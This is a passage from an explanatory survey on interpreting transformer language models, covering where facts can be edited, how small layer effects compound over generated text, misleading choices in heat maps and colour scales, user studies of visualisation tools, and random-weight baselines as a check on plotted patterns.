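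Later work mostly supports Hase and colleagues on choosing a layer. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared the best layer for each fact with one fixed layer for all facts. On a set of biographical facts, GPT-2 XL scored 0.890 with the best layer for each fact, 0.826 with the fixed layer and 0.689 with layers chosen by causal tracing. The fixed layer did better on most other datasets, coming within about 0.02 of the best possible score.

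*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an exception in LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing success followed almost the same curve across LLaDA's layers (a correlation of 0.98), but not across those of Dream, another model of this kind (0.33). In a model that also handles images, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) got better generalisation from editing traced layers than from editing the last three (75.0 against 70.9 on one measure). The last layers are a weak comparison, though, since the last layer was the worst place to edit GPT-J.

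In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that causal tracing, which locates facts by effects on the output, is a poor guide to where to edit. They suggest that it favours layers that turn a retrieved fact into an answer over those that retrieve it. They looked for the retrieving layers instead, for example by finding where a simple classifier could suddenly predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal state. Edits restricted to the MLPs in those layers held up better when the question became multiple-choice, and when the model was trained further to bring the old facts back. Locating a fact can therefore help with editing, but the benefit is a more durable edit, which a score on the original prompt does not measure.

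A successful edit to one part of a model also doesn't reliably show that the edited behaviour is located there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) optimised an edit to 16 attention heads that earlier methods had linked to truthfulness, out of the 1,024 in Alpaca-7B. The edit made the model's answers about as truthful as training the whole model did. Optimised edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well. When 24 heads were chosen at random and edited one at a time, editing a single head was enough in five cases.

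### From one token to a whole text

Most of these displays measure a single next token, but people read whole texts, and small effects accumulate. Suppose that skipping a layer changes 2% of token choices. If each choice is independent, the chance that a continuation of n tokens stays exactly the same is

(1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If 2% of token choices change, independently of one another, 82% of 10-token continuations would stay identical, along with about 13% of 100-token continuations and about 0.004% of 500-token ones. If 5% change, only 0.6% of 100-token continuations would stay identical. After the first difference, the two runs are continuing different texts, so comparing them token by token no longer makes sense.

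In the influence maps, where the text was fixed, late layers affected the next token but had little effect on later ones. When a model generates text, each chosen token becomes part of its input. A late layer that changes one token can therefore change all the text that follows, even if no attention head uses that layer's output.

The 13% is only a rough guide because changes are not spread evenly. Layers can easily change a choice between two nearly equally likely words, but rarely one that is almost certain. If no choices changed in half of all prompts and 4% changed in the other half, the average would still be 2%, but about 51% of 100-token texts would stay the same. A single prompt could come from either half, so a comparison needs many prompts and should report the spread as well as the average.

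Random sampling can also change the text, even when the layers stay the same. In the worked example, the intact model gives A a probability of 88%, and two independent samples pick the same token only 79% of the time. Greedy decoding, which Kapl and colleagues used for their accuracy tests, avoids this randomness by always taking the top token. Another option is to use the same random draws for both runs. Comparing the intact model with itself under different draws also gives a baseline for how much the text varies without any change to the layers.

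*A rigor-matched audit of periodic-step layer skipping for efficient llm inference* (2026) shows how much scores can vary between random seeds. It scored whole answers, using three seeds for each method. An intact model with 0.5 billion parameters solved 26%, 14% and 14% of the maths problems in GSM8K. ConfLayers, a layer-skipping method, solved 18% with the second seed, which is lower than the intact model's score with the first seed but higher than its score with the second.

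In the same audit, the effect of ConfLayers varied with the kind of score. In a model of 1.5 billion parameters, it cut the average maths score from 41% to 8% but raised the average ROUGE-L score on news summaries from 0.204 to 0.215, with an increase for all three seeds. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that a text shares, in order, with a reference text. A summary can score well by reusing the right phrases, while one wrong step usually makes a maths answer wrong.

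Finished answers also depend heavily on which layers are skipped together. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) skipped eight layers of LLaDA. When the method kept the skipped layers apart, the model retained 94% of its GSM8K accuracy and 60% of its score on HumanEval, a programming test. When the method allowed consecutive layers to be skipped, these figures fell to 40% and 8%. A curve made by skipping one layer at a time cannot show this difference.

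ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share in the same order, which is a poor measure of whether they agree in meaning. Suppose the reference is "The table is heavier than the chair". "The chair is heavier than the table" shares five of its seven words in order and scores 0.71, although it states the opposite. "The chair is lighter" agrees with the reference but scores only 0.36. *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface that can plot each document as a point coloured by the ROUGE score of its generated summary. The plot helps users find unusual summaries, but the colour alone would not reveal a reversed fact.

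Wang and Veitch scored meaning more directly by having language models judge each generated answer for truthfulness and informativeness. They multiplied the two averages so that a model could not score well with true but empty answers. They also compared the probabilities that the edited model gave to fixed true and false answers. By that measure, the 16 heads linked to truthfulness still looked slightly better than random ones, but they had no advantage in the generated answers. Raising the probability of a fixed true answer may not change the text if the model was unlikely to write either of the fixed answers.

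None of these scores measures how far the altered text departs from what the intact model would have written. The maths and summary scores compare each text with a reference, and the judges rate each text on its own, so two texts with equal scores may have little in common. To show each layer's effect on whole texts, one could plot the average number of tokens before the first difference and a judged similarity in meaning between the altered and original texts, each as a line against layer depth. A shaded band showing how much the intact model's own texts vary would show which layers have an effect beyond chance.

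## How can the drawing itself mislead?

A plot can misrepresent correct numbers through choices such as the limits of the colour scale, the colours, the order of the rows and the number of values that share a pixel. Plotting software often makes these choices by default.

### Stretched and clipped scales

Suppose two rows of an influence map contain the values (0.9, 0.8) and (0.02, 0.0178). Dividing each row by its largest value turns both into (1, 0.89), so they look the same even though the values in the first row are about 45 times as large. Stretching each row to run from 0 to 1, as Gromov and colleagues did in their map of angular distances, turns both into (1, 0), so even a difference of 0.0022 spans the full range of colour. Row scaling is fine for finding the largest cell in each row, but comparing rows requires a shared scale, or at least each row's range printed beside it.

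Separate panels have the same problem. If the software scales the maps of two models separately, a model whose layers barely affect each other can look just like one whose layers depend on each other heavily.

Clipping gives every value above a limit the same colour. Csordás and colleagues clipped their influence maps at 1, so ratios of 1.1 and 11 look identical. Without clipping, a single cell of 11 would squeeze everything from 0 to 1 into the bottom 9% of the scale. Giving clipped cells a separate colour still avoids this and shows where differences are hidden. A logarithmic scale, which spaces 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 equally, also works, but it cannot show 0 and it exaggerates differences between tiny values.

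A colour scale with one hue for positive numbers and another for negative ones needs its neutral colour at zero. Suppose the cosines between layers' contributions and their incoming states run from −0.2 to 0.8, and the software puts the neutral colour halfway, at 0.3. A layer with a cosine of 0.1 then gets the "negative" hue, so it appears to counteract its incoming state even though it slightly strengthens it.

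### Why rainbow colours create false borders

Many older heat maps use a rainbow scale, which runs from blue through cyan, green and yellow to red. The table gives the perceived lightness of these colours on a standard screen, from 0 for black to 100 for white.

| Value | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Blue | Cyan | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Lightness | 32 | 91 | 88 | 97 | 53 |

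The step from 0 to 0.25 changes the lightness by 59 points, but the step from 0.25 to 0.5 changes it by only 3. A similarity map whose values change smoothly from layer to layer could therefore seem to have a sharp border between two phases. The highest value is also darker than the middle ones. *Good Colour Maps* (2015) calls these effects false anomalies and flat spots, and *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that the uneven lightness has led people to miss signs of disease in medical images.

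Rainbow colours mislead colour-blind readers even more. *colorspace* (2019) draws a heat map of a volcano in rainbow colours and in a blue-yellow scale whose lightness changes steadily, then simulates how colour-blind readers would see both. The rainbow version often gives a false impression of the terrain.

Experiments on the rainbow colour scale have had mixed results. According to *A Review and Collation of Graphical Perception Knowledge for Visualization Recommendation* (2021), Liu and Heer found it the worst scale for putting colours in order, while Reda and colleagues did not reject it. A scale whose lightness rises steadily is still the safer choice for a grid of layers, where the reader needs to see which cells have higher values. A quick test is to print the plot in grey and check that the order of the values is still clear.

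### Patterns that come from the order of the rows

Unlike layers, attention heads, neurons and features have no natural order, so the order chosen for a plot can change the pattern a reader sees. Suppose heads 1 and 3 behave alike, as do heads 2 and 4, and the two pairs have nothing in common. Their similarity map is a checkerboard in numerical order, but the same values form two solid blocks when the heads are ordered 1, 3, 2, 4.

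The second order is more useful if the groups are real. But a method that puts similar rows next to each other will also produce some pattern from noise, and sorting heads by a random score always gives a smooth slope. Applying the same method to shuffled data shows how much of the pattern comes from the sorting.

A reader who confuses the two axes of an influence map would misread the direction of influence. If the map is dark for late layers because they pass little on, the reader would conclude that they receive little from earlier layers.

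### One pixel for many values

A pixel that stands for many values can show only a summary of them. Suppose it stands for 1,000 values, one of which is 1.0 and the rest 0.01. If the pixel shows the maximum (1.0), it looks the same as if all 1,000 values were 1.0. If it shows the mean (0.011), the one large value almost disappears, and with the median (0.01) it disappears completely.

For example, one image published online fits the internal state of LLaMA-2-7B for a whole prompt into a picture 1,000 pixels wide. The attention maps are on the left, with one row per layer. The right side has two rows per layer, one for the residual stream and one for the MLP neurons. Its maker published versions for a simple sum, a question about Shakespeare's birth year and a nonsense sentence about blue pencils, but doubted that the image was much use for interpretability.

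To make the rows fit, the maker kept only the largest value in each group of neighbouring entries. A residual state has 4,096 entries and an MLP has 11,008 neurons, so each pixel covers at least 4 entries in a residual-stream row or 11 neurons in an MLP row. This alone makes the MLP rows brighter. If 1% of the values in both were large, independently, about 4% of the residual-stream pixels would be bright, compared with about 10% of the MLP pixels. Unless the maker took absolute values first, a large negative value would also disappear whenever another value in its group was higher. If all rows shared one linear colour scale, the model's massive activations would make nearly everything else look dark.

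The image gives a sense of how much happens inside the model at once, but it can't support a claim about a single neuron because neighbouring neurons share a pixel.

Maps of maximum values also depend on how much text they were made from. Suppose a cell spikes at one in 10,000 token positions. A map made from 1,000 positions would include a spike about 10% of the time, while a map made from 100,000 positions would almost always include one. The second map would look brighter even though the model was the same.

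### What have experiments with readers measured?

In a study published in 2026, Cho and colleagues tested whether their teaching tool, Transformer Explainer, helps people understand transformers. Ninety people with little knowledge of generative AI each spent up to 45 minutes with either the tool, a blog post or a video, then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions. Users of the tool averaged 73.3%, significantly more than either of the other groups. Video viewers rated their own understanding about as highly as users of the tool did, but they scored no better than the blog's readers.

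The study measured understanding and satisfaction, but not speed. Its questions covered topics like what queries, keys and values do, so a good score doesn't show that someone could read an unfamiliar model's attention map correctly. An earlier study by the same team measured only satisfaction, and 74% of its 145 participants preferred the tool to the blog post.

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared Transformer Explainer with their own tool, *PatchLens*, which is built around a logit lens grid. Users can copy a state from one prompt to another by dragging a cell between the prompts' grids. In the study, 61 non-experts each used one of the tools and then answered 13 questions. PatchLens users got 7.44 right on average and Transformer Explainer users 8.66, but the uncertainty was too large to establish a difference. PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher, at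 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30. They also reported lower mental demand, and 21 of the 32 wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. This study, too, measured understanding and experience rather than speed.

Before designing the tool, Lincroft and colleagues watched 13 philosophy graduate students work with ordinary logit lens heat maps. Ten said they were only slightly or not at all familiar with heat maps. They had trouble relating the grid to the residual stream and were confused that the model predicts a token at every position. Such readers would need more than a caption explaining the colours.

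People can prefer a different drawing from the one they read most accurately. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to classify 200 article abstracts each. The interface marked words with high attention by background colour, text brightness or a bar under the word. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts rated the helpfulness of the bars between 1.57 and 1.75 on average, depending on the type of article, while background colour reached 2.58. The usual ranking of visual channels puts length above colour because people read values from it more accurately. Carvallo and colleagues see their result as contradicting this ranking, but someone skimming an abstract for important words doesn't need exact values. The study was small and measured perceived helpfulness and workload.

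### Grids or links?

The same connections between layers can be drawn as a grid or as nodes joined by lines. Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov (2017), in *Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations*, measured people's accuracy and speed with both. They showed 557 people recruited online a network of 258 cooking ingredients, with 1,090 links between ingredients that often appear together in recipes. Across ten kinds of question about connections, people using the node-and-link drawing were more accurate on five and less accurate on two. The grid was better for finding neighbours shared by two nodes.

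Okoe and colleagues found that people using the grid were faster on one path-following task because many of them gave up early, so comparing speed alone would have made the worse drawing look better.

The recipe network was sparse, with a density of 0.016 (links divided by the square of the number of nodes). An influence map of 32 layers has 496 pairs, which gives a density of 0.48. Okoe and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Ghoniem and colleagues on networks of 20 to 100 nodes with densities of 0.2 to 0.6, where grids did better once the networks were large and dense. They also cite work by Alper and colleagues in which grids were better for comparing networks with weighted links. A grid is therefore probably better for a full influence map, and a node-and-link drawing for a heavily pruned flow graph, where the reader has to follow a path. None of these experiments used transformers,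 though.

### Trusting a picture too readily

Visualisation research has traditionally tried to increase people's trust in AI. Marai (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, argues that the research should also address over-reliance.

In one experiment, 197 data scientists looked at charts showing how much each input affected a model's predictions of people's income. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw these false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable than people who saw the correct ones, but they were just as confident that they understood the charts and considered the model about as ready for use. Few people in either group expressed suspicion. The experiment also tested how accurately people read the charts, so it shows that someone can read a chart correctly without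 noticing that its content is wrong.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, studied 818 people, mostly non-experts, with charts explaining a loan model that favoured men. In a comparison of six existing kinds of chart, people who understood the model better trusted it slightly less (a correlation of −0.28), mainly because they noticed the bias. One kind, which shows how the output changes as a single input varies, had the second-lowest comprehension score and the highest trust. How well people thought they understood the model was only weakly related to how well they did (0.33). Comprehension scores were much higher when a chart stated the size and direction of each effect (39.0 on average) than when readers had to infer them (23.5).

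Both studies used models with a few named inputs. Layer plots are harder to check against common sense, so readers could over-trust them even more, but neither study tested this.

### Would a random model give the same picture?

One of the best checks is to make the same plot for a model with the same architecture but random weights. Any pattern that remains must come from the architecture, the input text or the method, because the random model has not been trained.

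Some familiar patterns should survive this check. Even if a random model spread its attention evenly, the first column of its attention maps would still be the brightest. In a similarity map, suppose each layer adds a vector at right angles to everything before it and a tenth as long as the current state. For states k layers apart,

cosine = 1 / √(1.01ᵏ)

This gives 0.995 for neighbouring layers, 0.95 for layers 10 apart and 0.86 for layers 31 apart. A bright diagonal that fades towards the corners therefore appears without any training.

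*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain scan of a dead salmon, in which standard statistics found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper reproduces the error with a randomly initialised BERT model and 300 sentences from film reviews. In a grid of layers and principal components, it colours each cell whose values correlate with positive or negative sentiment at the 5% significance level, and several cells pass. In a grid of 1,024 cells, about 51 would pass that test by chance, so testing many cells at once requires a stricter threshold.

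The same paper shows how a random baseline can overturn a more plausible reading. A common line plot shows how accurately a probe, which is a simple classifier, can predict some property from each layer's states. For sentiment in the trained BERT model, every layer did far better than guessing. It would be natural to conclude that training had taught every layer to represent sentiment. But when the researchers trained the same probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT, they could not statistically distinguish any layer of the trained model from the random ones. They calculated

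p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random models)

If 7 of 100 random models matched a layer, p would be 8/101, or about 0.08.

A random model can do well because different words still produce different states after passing through random layers, and a probe can learn which words are positive. Doing better than guessing is therefore not evidence that BERT learned about sentiment. The result does not prove that BERT learned nothing about it either, and BERT's later layers did show a rising advantage over the random copies.

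Other readings passed the check at least in part. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random models. For the latitude and longitude of places, the final layers of a small Pythia model clearly beat them. The check takes little compute, because 20 random models are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

### Choosing the baseline and a second statistic

The random weights should have a realistic size, since size alone can change a plot. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) drew random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. They used sparse autoencoders to split each model's states into features, much as transcoders do with MLP outputs. A language model described each feature, and they scored each description by how well it predicted where the feature was active. When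 they plotted these scores by layer for Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random models overlapped.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and this did distinguish the models. The spread increased with depth in the trained model, while the random models' features mostly continued to respond to one or a few tokens. A feature could therefore score well on the first plot only because it was easy to describe, for example because it responded to a single word.

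Randomising a model in stages can show which layers a picture depends on. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies a procedure by Adebayo and colleagues to maps of which parts of an image affected a classification. The procedure randomises the deepest layers first, works back towards the input, and compares each new map with the original. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what those layers have learned. The maps in this paper changed a great deal.

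### Shuffles, new prompts and a test by intervention

Shuffling the words of a prompt tests whether a pattern depends on the text's meaning or grammar. If an influence map looks the same for scrambled text, it would be hard to interpret as a picture of reasoning. But some shuffles make patterns look significant too easily. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, found that shuffling a quantity across positions destroyed its smoothness, so every smooth quantity seemed significant by comparison. The paper used untrained networks as a baseline instead. Shuffling the order of the layers in a similarity map would have the same flaw, because neighbouring layers are alike even in a random model.

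Trying new prompts shows whether a pattern depends on the wording of the original one. In the workshop for PatchLens, one student gave a model the pairs "man: woman", "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the model's final prediction of "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This might reflect a gender stereotype, but the student was unsure how to generalise from it. A better test would use many occupations and reverse the order of the pairs. Repeating the work with several seeds is a similar check for plots that involve randomness, such as t-SNE projections or plots of newly trained models.

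An intervention can then test an interpretation of the picture. In a PatchLens example, the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower, and the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at the word "Tower" in layer 20. If the hidden state there carries the location, copying it into a prompt about the Colosseum should change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", and it does. The test is stricter if the researcher writes down the prediction first and also copies a state that should have no such effect, such as one from an unrelated word in the same layer. Lincroft and colleagues note that researchers normally repeat such experiments across layers, positions and pairs of prompts instead of relying on one successful patch.
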